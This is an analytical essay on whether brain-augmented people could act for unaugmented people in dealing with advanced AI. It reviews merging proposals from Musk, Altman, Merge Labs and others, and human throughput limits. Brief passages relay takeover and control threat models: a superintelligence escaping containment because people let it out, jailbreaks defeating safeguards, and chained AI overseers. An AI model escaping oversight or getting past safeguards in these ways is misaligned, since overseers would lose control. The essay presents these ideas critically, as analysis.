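# Augmented humans as intermediaries between people and advanced AI: the case for and against

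## The proposal and the argument for it

An augmented intermediary is a person with artificially enhanced mental abilities who deals with advanced AI on behalf of people without them. Advanced AI means AI systems more capable than unaugmented experts at most intellectual work. The proposal responds to a worry that ordinary people will come to depend on these systems without being able to follow their reasoning or judge their offers. If an implant or a closely coupled AI system let a few people follow that reasoning, they might monitor the advanced AI, negotiate with it, explain it to everyone else, or even make decisions on everyone else's behalf.

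Elon Musk, the entrepreneur, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both argued for a better-known idea called merging, which means joining human minds to AI systems. Its supporters usually want everyone to merge, in which case nobody would need an intermediary. Intermediaries would have a role if only some people merged, because the others couldn't afford it or didn't want the surgery.

### Basic terms

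An augmented human is a person whose mental abilities exceed the ordinary human range because of an implant, a drug, a genetic change or close coupling to an AI system. For example, a woman would be augmented if a memory implant let her recall every clause of every contract she had ever read. Everyone else is unaugmented, including people who use ordinary software.

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines human enhancement as technology that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal, or gives her a capability normal people lack. A calculator doesn't qualify, because it does the sum without improving the user's own arithmetic. To cover such cases, Erler and Müller add a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which includes any technological improvement in decision-making or mental performance, whether or not the person herself changes. Examples include a program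 that gives financial advice, a device that only warns its wearer when her attention wanders, and one that sharpens her attention by stimulating the brain. The intermediary proposal needs something close to enhancement in the narrow sense. If better software were enough, people could use it themselves and would have no reason to send an augmented person.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Invasive BCIs use surgically implanted electrodes. Non-invasive ones pick up brain activity from outside the skull, with less risk but a blurrier signal. Erler and Müller point out that a paralysed person who uses a BCI to control a tablet by thought already has a capability that healthy people lack, even though her doctors intended the device as therapy. But the device does not make her better at understanding a machine, so having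 a BCI does not by itself make someone an augmented human in the sense above.

A hybrid is an augmented human whose brain works with an AI system to produce her decisions or speech. The clearest small-scale model comes from Rekimoto (2019), who proposed the phrase "human-AI integration" in *Homo Cyberneticus* for arrangements in which the AI is part of the person and no longer a separate thing she talks to. One of his projects turns silent mouth movements into speech. Ultrasound images the inside of the mouth, and a neural network converts the images into a voice. The user hears the result and learns to move her lips and tongue to improve the network's output, so both her brain and the network shape the voice.

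Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, its users or humanity want. A heating system that halves a family's bill by switching off the radiators in January is misaligned with the family, because they also want to stay warm.

The heating example is easy because the family understands heating. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* asks what alignment could mean when the machine has options for which people have no concepts. He imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. In one scenario, the humans may inform the ants but may not act for them. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but when a fungus strikes the colonies, they have no way to explain infectious disease. Conitzer explicitly excludes the possibility that people merge with AI or that AI enhances their minds. The intermediary proposal allows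 this for a few of the ants. It is less clear that this helps the colony, since an altered ant that understands the fungus still has to explain it to the others.

### From Licklider to Vinge

The idea of a close partnership between people and machines goes back at least to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly". When he tried to record his working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. A computer could take over that work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and guessed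 that the period of symbiosis before then would last 15 years, though it might be 10 or 500.

Licklider also described two arrangements that he did not count as symbiosis. In the "mechanically extended man", the human supplies all the direction and the machine extends the person's reach or sight. In "humanly extended machines", the remaining people do whatever the engineers failed to automate. Rekimoto later reinterpreted both as directions that augmentation might take. The humanly extended machine is the bad outcome for an intermediary, because she would be included only to provide the human presence that a law or a nervous public demanded.

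Licklider's operator worked for himself or his employer, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), other people's fate also depends on coupling humans to computers. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought this approach was very likely much easier than pure AI, since it starts from a working mind.

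Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a mind from scratch, but admitted that he could not show this. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might well be kinder than an amplified human one. In the best future he could imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered receive "benign treatment", perhaps along with the appearance of being in charge. The idea of humanity divided into altered and unaltered people was therefore in print by 1993, along with an objection that is still a leading one. Vinge did not ask the altered people to speak for anyone else. Under the intermediary proposal they would have that duty, and the main difficulty is showing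 that they could and would carry it out.

### Four things an intermediary might do

In an invented example, a city of a million unaugmented residents relies on an AI system to run its water and power, and there is no longer enough of either. The city sends Ana, who has a brain implant and an AI assistant, to agree on rationing rules with the system. Ana acts for the city, so economists would call her the agent and the city the principal. What she may do for the city depends on which of four roles it has given her.

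As an interpreter, Ana explains what the AI is doing. For example, she tells the city council why it proposes cutting off one district's water every other night. The residents have to trust that she understands the system and reports on it honestly. They still make every decision themselves, and they can send a second interpreter and compare the two accounts.

As a negotiator, she bargains with the system. The residents now also have to trust her to press for what they want and not to trade away something they would have kept, in an exchange that may be too fast or too complex for them to follow. They can still refuse the deal she brings back.

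An overseer can stop the system. Suppose it begins shutting down substations at night and Ana is the overseer. There is no time for a vote, and she may black out a hospital whether she halts the system or leaves it running. The residents are trusting her judgement under pressure as well as her honesty and loyalty, and any check on her comes after the harm.

As the city's representative, Ana decides which districts go short, and her decision binds the residents. Their wishes count only to the extent that she understands them correctly. Political theorists have long disputed what entitles anyone to decide for others in this way, and Conitzer's ants illustrate how badly it can go when the representative understands far more than those represented. In his last scenario, humans set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. The ants cannot object and don't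 know the question has come up. The council concludes, over some dissent, that they would probably like a few of their number to travel at close to the speed of light.

Each of these roles requires more trust than the one before because the residents keep less power. With an interpreter they still make every decision, with a negotiator they keep a veto, with an overseer they can review what happened afterward, and with a representative they can at most replace her. This order is based on formal powers, and actual influence can differ. If nobody in the city can check Ana's explanations and the council always acts on them, then Ana, though formally an interpreter, decides about as much as a representative would.

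### Borderline cases

A resident who asks a chatbot what the water system is doing and passes the answer on to her neighbours is a weak example of an intermediary, because she does only part of an interpreter's job and her own abilities haven't changed. The extended mind thesis could make her a stronger one. It holds that an outside device can become part of a person's mind under certain conditions, and Erler and Müller take three from the philosopher Andy Clark: the device is reliably available and regularly used, the person accepts its information more or less automatically, and she can get at that information easily when she needs it. A devoted chatbot user might meet all three. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial, and it is also an awkward guide to choosing an intermediary, because a user who questions the machine less has a better claim to form one mind with it but gives her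 neighbours less reason to ask her instead of the chatbot.

A person with an implant that drafts speech is a hybrid by any definition. The device detects what she means to say, an AI system puts it into sentences, and she approves or rejects them. An observer would find it hard to tell which parts of a sentence came from her.

The most extreme form of augmentation is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain. It might have her memories and loyalties, and might run much faster than she does, or as many copies at once. An emulated Ana could probably keep pace with the city's AI most easily. But philosophers disagree about whether the copy would still be Ana, and the residents might reasonably feel that a program, rather than a person, was talking to the AI for them.

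### The six premises

The argument for augmented intermediaries has six premises, reconstructed here from what the proposal needs in order to work. The wording is not taken from any one author.

1. Augmented people can keep up with advanced AI well enough to be useful. Ana need not match the city's AI, but she has to follow it closely enough to notice a bad rule. Part of the question concerns throughput, the rate in bits per second at which information passes through a person or device. Vinge thought that a direct link carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million.
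2. What they say and decide is their own and not the machine's. Otherwise the city has appointed the maker of Ana's assistant.
3. Their values stay human. The danger is value drift, a change in what someone cares about that they did not choose and would earlier have rejected. After ten years with the implant Ana might find that she no longer minds much whether the old and the sick go short.
4. They side with unaugmented people when interests conflict. Ana could keep perfectly human values and still fail this test, since looking after one's own kind is a human value too. Her implant runs on the electricity that the city is rationing.
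5. Unaugmented people can authorise and check them. The residents have to be able to appoint Ana, judge her work and dismiss her, although they could not have done the work themselves.
6. No other arrangement does better.

If all six premises hold, unaugmented people have good reason to let augmented people deal with advanced AI for them. The premises can be weaker for more limited roles. As long as Ana only explains, a second interpreter provides much of the checking that premise 5 requires, and her loyalty matters mainly where a slanted explanation would benefit her. If she acts as a representative, every premise must hold nearly in full. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all six are true at about 53 per cent.

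Premise 6 is a comparison, so it can fail even if augmented humans would make good intermediaries. One alternative is the AI delegate, an AI system that acts for a particular person or group under their instructions. Another is to use AI systems as the intermediaries. *AGI Chaining*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk, describes a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong for a chain of AI systems, each more advanced than the one before. People need to understand and trust only the first, which checks the second, and so on up to a system that no human could assess. Armstrong regarded this as a very conservative design with a large opportunity cost, and did not expect it to bring about anything near the best possible future. Still, it is meant to address the same gap in understanding without altering anyone's brain.

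The premises are not really independent either, because whatever strengthens the first may weaken others. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, gives a simple model of the conflict between keeping up and remaining the author of one's decisions. Let $\Phi_H$ be the processing capacity of a natural brain and $\Delta\Phi'$ the capacity that a machine adds through a BCI. The sum $\Phi_H + \Delta\Phi'$ has no upper limit, since engineers can go on improving the machine. Kitamura then assumes that any processing which directly determines whether a person's consent is valid must take place in her own brain. The brain can consult the machine, but the flow of information between them, $I_{\text{flow}}$, cannot exceed what the brain can handle. The capacity for genuine consent, $I_{\text{BMI}}$, depends on the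 brain and on this flow, and increases with both, so that

$$I_{\text{BMI}} = g(\Phi_H, I_{\text{flow}}) \leq g(\Phi_H, \Phi_H).$$

The right-hand side is a constant, so the amount Ana can genuinely consent to stays below a fixed limit however powerful the machine becomes. In Kitamura's scenario, the ability of AI grows exponentially and at some point exceeds that limit.

Kitamura presents no measurements, and the ceiling follows almost directly from the assumption about where consent happens. A believer in the extended mind would reject that assumption. The model also does not specify how high the ceiling is. Patients consent to operations they could not follow step by step, and perhaps Ana could approve a rationing scheme in the same way. But a surgeon's patient relies on other people who understand surgery, and in the city Ana was supposed to be the person others relied on to understand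 the scheme.

Kitamura proposes getting around the ceiling by enlarging the brain itself with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The added tissue counts as the user's own brain, so her capacity to consent grows with it. But Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to a person's identity, and therefore favours combining an organoid with a machine to keep the tissue small. Identity and values are different, but the less certain the residents are that the person who returns from the clinic is still Ana, the less they can rely on her to care about what Ana cared about. If the organoid raises such doubts, it strengthens the first two premises but weakens the third.

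## Who has proposed it, and in what form

Musk, Altman and others want people to merge with AI on a mass scale. Fewer authors propose augmenting only soldiers or researchers, who would then work on behalf of unaugmented people. None of the proposals covers all of Ana's position, but several include part of it.

### Musk's third layer

Elon Musk's case for merging rests on a simplified picture of the brain, in which the limbic system, deep inside, produces emotions and basic drives, and the cortex around it does most of the reasoning. In 2018 remarks quoted in organism.earth's *Elon Musk*, he described the cortex as "mostly in service to the limbic system" and said that most of its computing power goes toward trying to make the limbic system happy.

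He adds a third layer to these, made up of a person's phone, computer and applications. Muskwiki's *Merging with AI*, an anonymous compilation of his interviews, quotes him telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that anyone with such devices is "already a cyborg". He thinks the channel between the second and third layers is too narrow, because people type slowly and have to read the answer off a screen. Neuralink, the BCI company he founded in 2016, aims to widen that channel. The digital layer might then serve the older parts of the brain much as the cortex already serves the limbic system, and a very capable machine would work to satisfy ordinary human wants.

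Musk stated the conclusion about safety most openly in 2016, when he said that nobody need fear an AI dictator if "we are the AI, collectively". His 2024 version of the argument starts from the phones people carry and leaves the safety point mostly implicit. Muskwiki paraphrases him as expecting a deeper fusion in roughly ten to fifteen years, with implants replacing phones once the implants are safe and offer superhuman abilities and a memory backup.

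Musk concludes more from the comparison with the cortex than it supports. A person's cortex and limbic system grow from the same genes and die together, so the cortex has little to gain at the limbic system's expense. A digital layer would probably belong to a company, run partly on distant servers and keep running after its user died. More bandwidth would let the user's wants reach the machine faster, but it would also let the machine's output shape those wants faster, so bandwidth alone doesn't determine which would end up serving the other.

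Even if the comparison holds, it does little to support the case for an intermediary. Ana's digital layer would serve her own limbic system. Her thirst would guide the machine directly, while the thirst of a resident across the city would affect it only if Ana happened to care. Similarly, merging "collectively" leaves no outside party for the AI to dictate to only if everyone merges. If a tenth of the population merges, the "we" excludes the other nine tenths.

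Existing implants fall far short of these proposals. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink device. Electrodes on fine threads in his motor cortex let him move a cursor by thinking about it. Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg, but the implant mainly restores his ability to use a computer.

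### Altman's one team

Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* presents merging with AI as a way to avoid conflict between species. Altman expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because it could produce a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, he writes, humans may turn out to be a "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do) for digital intelligence.

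Altman leaves the form of the merge open. It might involve electrodes, or people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thinks it has already started, citing phones that tell people what to do, social media feeds that determine how they feel and search engines that decide what they think. In each example the influence runs from the machine to the person, and Altman admits he had been getting extremely addicted to the internet. If this is the early stage of merging, it is poor preparation for an intermediary whose job would include resisting the AI's influence.

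Altman does not mention people who decline to merge. His first sentence lists "a genetically enhanced species" beside AI as something that might surpass humans. If enhanced people could count as a rival species, so could merged people. Merging only part of humanity would then create two groups that could each claim to be dominant, which the merge was supposed to prevent. Altman could reply that he wants everyone on the team. But members of a single species often fight over things that only one of them can have, and he does not explain how an electrode or a chatbot would make people care about each other's well-being.

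Altman's other statements point in different directions. A critical essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" would be uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them.

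### Merge Labs

Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, a BCI company that launched publicly on 15 January 2026. The same day, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI would take part in the company's first funding round and work with it on AI models for scientific research. OpenAI did not give a figure, but Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) put the round at $252 million and reported that the other investors included Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. OpenAI describes Altman as a founder "in a personal capacity".

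Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. An electrode detects only the neurons near it, and pushing it deeper risks damage and scarring. Ultrasound can penetrate several centimetres, and co-founder Sumner Norman told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that it can still resolve detail of about a hundred microns. By itself, ultrasound gives only a blurred picture of what the neurons are doing, so the company hopes to add proteins to them to make their activity easier to detect. Ultrasound might also be able to alter that activity, so the device could in principle write to the brain as well as read from it.

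Patients could use very little of this today. The first device might sit on the dura, the membrane that surrounds the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. The founders have not explained how the proteins would reach the neurons. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, but notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a post quoted by Observer, the company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

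OpenAI expects such interfaces to need AI that can interpret what a user intends from limited and noisy signals. That would make the user a hybrid, because software would infer her meaning before anything acted on it. Alex Blania, a founder of Merge Labs, hopes the device will help people be more creative and "understand things better" when very capable AI arrives. This is close to the first premise of the intermediary argument, but Blania wants it to hold for every user. Nobody at Merge Labs has suggested that its users should act on behalf of others.

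The stated aim is universal access. OpenAI writes of an interface for "anyone", and Mikhail Shapiro, another founder, wants the technology to suit "as many people as possible". The plan is to get there gradually, starting with medical trials. If the treatment remains anywhere near as expensive as Core Memory suggests, the first healthy users will be rich or have an employer or government that pays. For years, a small number of people could have a fast connection to AI while everybody else types. The company has plans for ending that period but has published nothing on what its first users would owe everybody else in the meantime.

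### Competing with the machines, or becoming them

In a set of slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the technologist Trent McConaghy reaches a similar programme by ruling out the alternatives. He calls it "bci/acc", for accelerating BCIs. He argues that caging a superintelligent AI won't work, because it will spread across many computers and because people are gullible enough to let it out. He also argues that slowing development won't work, because there are "no actual brakes", and that adding safeguards to a finished model invites endless jailbreaks, tricks that get round them. He is more favourable to aligning an AI while it grows, beginning when it is about as capable as a person, but he thinks the most promising idea is a "competitive substrate", hardware that would let humans keep up with AI. He gives each rejected option only a slide or two, which is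 thin support for a conclusion that depends on rejecting nearly all of them.

McConaghy's path begins with consumer gadgets. A user might send a silent message with her eyes or a non-invasive BCI and read the reply as subtitles on her glasses. A camera in the glasses would record what she saw, giving her something like perfect memory, and friends could converse by exchanging AI-generated pictures. McConaghy then expects demand to move beyond non-invasive devices, since consumers will envy patients who have better ones for medical reasons. He predicts that Western governments will allow this because of AI risk, or that smaller, more ambitious countries will do it first.

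Eventually each user would have a silicon "co-brain" with at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of the biological one. At first the slow connection between them would keep the silicon part unimportant. As bandwidth rose, the silicon part would equal the brain, then far exceed it, and finally the person would run on a "pure silicon stack". McConaghy reminds his audience that "it's all still you", arguing that a bicycle or a keyboard also becomes part of the person who uses it.

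He wants BCIs for "the masses" and does not give anyone a duty to represent others. He also does not discuss people who refuse BCIs. His reasoning should worry them, though, because someone who could not compete with a superintelligent AI could not compete with a superintelligent former human either.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, had already taken a darker view of the same process in his book *The Artilect War* (2005). "Artilect" is his term for an artificial intellect vastly superior to a human one. He expected humanity to split between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them, and he feared a war between the two that would kill billions. His Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding machine components to their own brains. De Garis does not cast them as mediators, though their ties to both sides might seem to suit them to the role. He thought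 the machine part would eventually dwarf the brain, making a cyborg an artilect in all but appearance, and that Terrans would fear cyborgs as they feared other artilects.

McConaghy and de Garis agree that the machine part will outgrow the biological part, but they disagree about whether the original person will remain. Even if McConaghy is right that the person remains, Ana could serve as an intermediary only if the residents of her city believed that the mostly silicon Ana was still the person they appointed. De Garis's Terrans suggest that many of them might not.

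### Dean's mixed society

Among the authors who imagine large-scale augmentation, Thomas Dean, a computer scientist at Brown and Stanford, pays the most attention to people who stay unaltered. In *The Inverted Matrix*, written in 2017 or later, he expects them to share the planet with cyborgs and AI systems, and hopes all three will govern it together. He gives the cyborgs a surprisingly small role. He thinks invasive neural interfaces may eventually improve communication with computers, but that for now ordinary language is the best high-bandwidth channel anyone has devised.

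In Dean's proposal, AI does the representing. Each person would have a personal AI system that acted as teacher, confidante, negotiator and life coach. A hierarchy of AI systems above these would learn what their constituents needed and represent them in worldwide decisions. Billions of people could then reach agreements on matters such as the climate. Dean insists that human beings would make the final decisions. He is proposing what this report calls AI delegates, one of the alternatives in the sixth premise.

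Dean's reasons also bear on how well augmented humans would do the job. Even a head of government with many aides cannot absorb everything relevant to a major decision, and an augmented person might absorb more. But Dean thinks temperament is the larger obstacle. People misread intentions, take offence and stop thinking clearly once they are angry. Following the biologist Robert Trivers, he adds that people deceive themselves so as to deceive others more convincingly, which helps when two people bargain but does harm when billions have to agree. He writes that people want to be faster and smarter but need to be less selfish and short-sighted. If he is right, an implant that only sped up Ana's thinking might make her a quicker negotiator for the city without improving her bad temper.

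Dean's remedy is for the personal systems to monitor signs of stress and step in before their users lose control. The same data would help the systems infer what people want, which he thinks polls cannot reveal because people often do not know themselves. But a system that has spent years correcting a resident's biases and calming her down has helped to form the opinion on water rationing that it later passes to the network, and Dean does not resolve this circularity. Conitzer's council had a similar difficulty with the ants, although it did not also train them. Dean accepts that building a balanced and trustworthy assistant will be a challenge, and relies largely on "savvy consumers" to find the benevolent ones.

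### Augmenting only a few

The UK Ministry of Defence comes closer to the idea of augmented people as a link. Its 2021 report *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, written with the German armed forces' planning office, calls augmentation a "binding agent" between people and machines. The ministry expects success in war to depend less on having the most advanced technology than on combining people and machines well.

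Soldiers already act for others, under orders and the law, so an augmented soldier would have a source of authority that the users of Merge Labs would lack. She would also belong to a minority, with an unaugmented majority still there to protect. But the link joins her to her own side's machines, and nobody is asking her to explain an advanced AI to the public or bargain with it. The ministry also argues that defence cannot wait for others to settle the ethics of augmentation, so the people she acts for might have little say in whether soldiers should be augmented.

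*Cyborgism* (2023), a post with an appendix by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, is about a different minority, researchers trying to solve alignment before someone builds an AI that takes control of the future away from humanity. The proposal depends on distinguishing agents, which have goals and choose actions to achieve them, from base language models, which developers have trained only to predict text. A base model continues a document in some plausible direction and easily drifts off course. Developers usually treat this drift as a defect and train it away, which makes the model more like an agent. *Cyborgism* recommends leaving the model as it is and having a human supply the goals.

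The main tool is an interface called Loom, which displays the model's text as a branching tree. The researcher asks for several continuations, prunes those that no longer follow the line of thought, and continues from the best. She can return to any earlier point to try again, and with practice she learns to predict how the model will respond. A "cyborg" here is a system in which human and machine both contribute thoughts but only human preferences coordinate them. The proposal does not require surgery, although its more speculative later stages include recordings of brain activity as an input and "hiveminds", in which people share models tuned to their own ways of thinking.

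The post acknowledges that most of the evidence that this works is anecdotal. It also warns that each improvement to a cyborg's tools may hand a little more of the steering to the model, because autonomy can make a tool more useful, as it does for a missile that corrects its own course. Records of how people steer the model could also be used to automate the steering. The post's greatest worry is that the tools would help those who are making AI more powerful. If softer measures fail, it suggests restricting access to the tools, which would deliberately keep the augmented group small. Since 2023 the leading developers have concentrated on agents, so having a human do all the steering is now further from common practice than when the post appeared.

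Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades, wants a form of augmentation that involves much less AI. Under his "back off and augment" approach, governments would stop the development of more capable AI, and scientists would use the time to make some humans considerably more intelligent. Those people would then try to solve alignment. They would not need to follow a machine that outpaces them, because none would exist during the halt. This removes most of the difficulty in the first premise, but it requires a worldwide halt, which nobody has yet achieved.

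Both groups of researchers would work on behalf of everyone else, though nobody would have chosen them. They would produce a method for building safe AI, which other experts could inspect to some extent before anyone relied on it. Ana's decisions about tonight's water supply leave no time for such inspection. Yudkowsky's small group would also be a temporary measure. Torres quotes him describing a happy future in which people have become digital beings in computer simulations, so augmenting a few researchers would be a cautious first step towards a much wider change.

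### What happens to those who decline

Advocates of merging who discuss refusal tend to predict that it will not last. D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, told the TED conference in 2026 that someone at work would get the technology first, and that those who held out would eventually give in, as they did with the smartphone. Politico reported his remarks in an article that caltrek excerpted in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*, an online forum. Torres quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil as writing that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

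Torres takes this line of thought to be the real meaning of the merging programme. Torres argues that elites will merge to survive superintelligence and leave everyone else behind, because rich people who live in gated communities and build private bunkers will not share the cloud with the poor. On this account, those who merge by uploading would have no bodies and could exchange memories at will, which would make them a new species, so even they would not be preserving humanity. Everyone else would lose their economic and political usefulness and become disposable.

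The essay goes beyond its evidence in one important place, where Torres writes that by Altman's own account the unmerged "will be enslaved and then eliminated". In his 2017 post, Altman predicted conflict between species and thought humans might fade into an evolutionary side branch, but he did not predict that individuals who decline to merge would be enslaved or eliminated. The claim that the rich will keep the technology to themselves is also a judgement about their character. Merge Labs says it wants the opposite, and companies that make consumer devices generally earn more by selling to everyone.

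A weaker version of the criticism still holds after these objections. It assumes only the competition that Phoenix and McConaghy themselves predict, not a plot by elites. If integration is as advantageous as they expect, people who stay out will lose jobs and influence to people who join, even if nobody intends it. They may be free to refuse in the sense that a person is free to do without a bank account. Most advocates of merging see this pressure as a reason to expect that everyone will join, but it would leave people with religious objections, or a medical condition that rules out the procedure, with less and less bargaining power.

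*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, interprets Altman's "one team" as all humans and all machines, which fits his text better than Torres's reading does. It also raises the possibility, drawn mostly from science fiction, that people would merge with one another as well as with computers until few separate individuals remained. The hiveminds in *Cyborgism* and McConaghy's picture conversations are small steps in that direction. An intermediary has to be a distinct person whom others can appoint and dismiss, and it is hard to see how they could dismiss one member of a shared mind.

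### Merging for all and intermediaries for some

The proposals therefore support the expectation that intermediaries belong to partial or early augmentation, but the role would mostly be an unintended result of these plans, in the years when some people had merged and others had not. Musk, Altman, Merge Labs and McConaghy all want merging on a mass scale, and none of them assigns the merged any duty to the unmerged. The three proposals for augmenting a minority would have that minority work for others, but as soldiers or researchers rather than as representatives to an advanced AI. Dean wants unaltered people to have representatives, but he wants machines to fill that role.

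If nearly everyone expects to merge with AI within a decade, an intermediary is needed only temporarily, and she may treat the unaugmented fairly because they will soon be her equals. But if a large group never merges, she or her successors will hold the position indefinitely, over people who are less and less able to replace her.

Supporters of intermediaries also cannot use the safety argument for merging. Musk and Altman think merging is safe because it removes the division between humans and AI. An arrangement with intermediaries keeps a division and places a person between the two sides, so its safety depends on how that person behaves.

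| Proposal | Who is augmented | How close the link with AI is | Whom they act for | What becomes of the unaugmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Eventually most people | Implant connecting the cortex to a digital layer | Themselves | Not discussed in the interviews above |
| Altman | Humanity in general | Anything from friendship with a chatbot to electrodes | The combined "team" | Not discussed; without a merge, humanity may fade away |
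| Merge Labs | Patients first, then as many people as possible | Ultrasound and proteins, with AI interpreting intent | Themselves | Free to decline; nothing further said |
| McConaghy | "The masses" | Increasing until the person is entirely silicon | Themselves, in competition with AI | Not discussed; market pressure to join |
| De Garis's Cyborgists | Those who want to become artilects | Machine parts that come to dwarf the brain | Themselves | Terrans fear and oppose them |
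| Dean | Some people, alongside unaltered humans | Conversation now, perhaps neural interfaces later | Themselves; AI systems do the representing | Share in government through personal AI systems |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Military personnel | Varies; augmentation binds person and machine | The state | Remain the public that the forces protect |
| *Cyborgism* | A small group of alignment researchers | Close work with a language model through software | Humanity, without appointment | Benefit if the research succeeds |
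| Yudkowsky | A small number of people | None required; AI development halts | Humanity, without appointment | Wait for alignment, then may change too |

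## Can an augmented person keep up with advanced AI?

In arguing for Neuralink, Musk assumes that people lag behind machines because information enters and leaves their brains too slowly. If that is right, a faster connection would help Ana follow the city's AI, but it would help little if the brain itself is the slow part.

### Ten bits per second

Throughput measures how fast a person's choices determine an outcome. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, described throughput to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions someone can make in a second. Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of typing, where hitting a different key changes the text but hitting the same key harder does not.

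Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. At five characters a word,

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

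Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters.

To check whether slow hand movements explained the result, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements. One champion memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then spent about seven seconds turning the cube. If hand speed were the main limit, the turning should have taken far longer than the memorising. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is about 5 bits per second.

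The figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech across 17 languages but 13 for listening to a talk in English, probably because the two calculations allow for different amounts of predictability. The paper focuses on a much larger gap, between what the senses take in and what a person acts on. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so a person acts on roughly one bit in every hundred million that arrive.

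Critics object that the estimate ignores most of what a nervous system does. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 joint groups with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second. Zheng and Meister would presumably answer that most of those positions follow from one another and people don't choose them separately. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a related objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which accounts for most of a human's throughput.

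Neither objection helps Ana much, because following an argument about water rationing takes deliberate thought. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

A more hopeful objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Jiang allows that the brain might contain a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that no experiment has yet measured, and treats its speed as an open empirical question. But Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have much the same timing, perhaps because they all have to control muscles that contract at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to control a body may have had no use for thoughts much faster than the body could act. This argument rests on evolutionary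 intuition rather than measurement.

Throughput also does not measure the quality of a choice. A brilliant hydraulic engineer and a poor one might type equally fast. When Ana rejects a rationing plan, she transmits a single bit, but that decision could matter a great deal to the city. The limit of 10 bits per second restricts how much new material she can take in and act on before the deadline, but how well she judges that material depends on her knowledge and reasoning, which a wider channel does not improve by itself.

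### What implants can do so far

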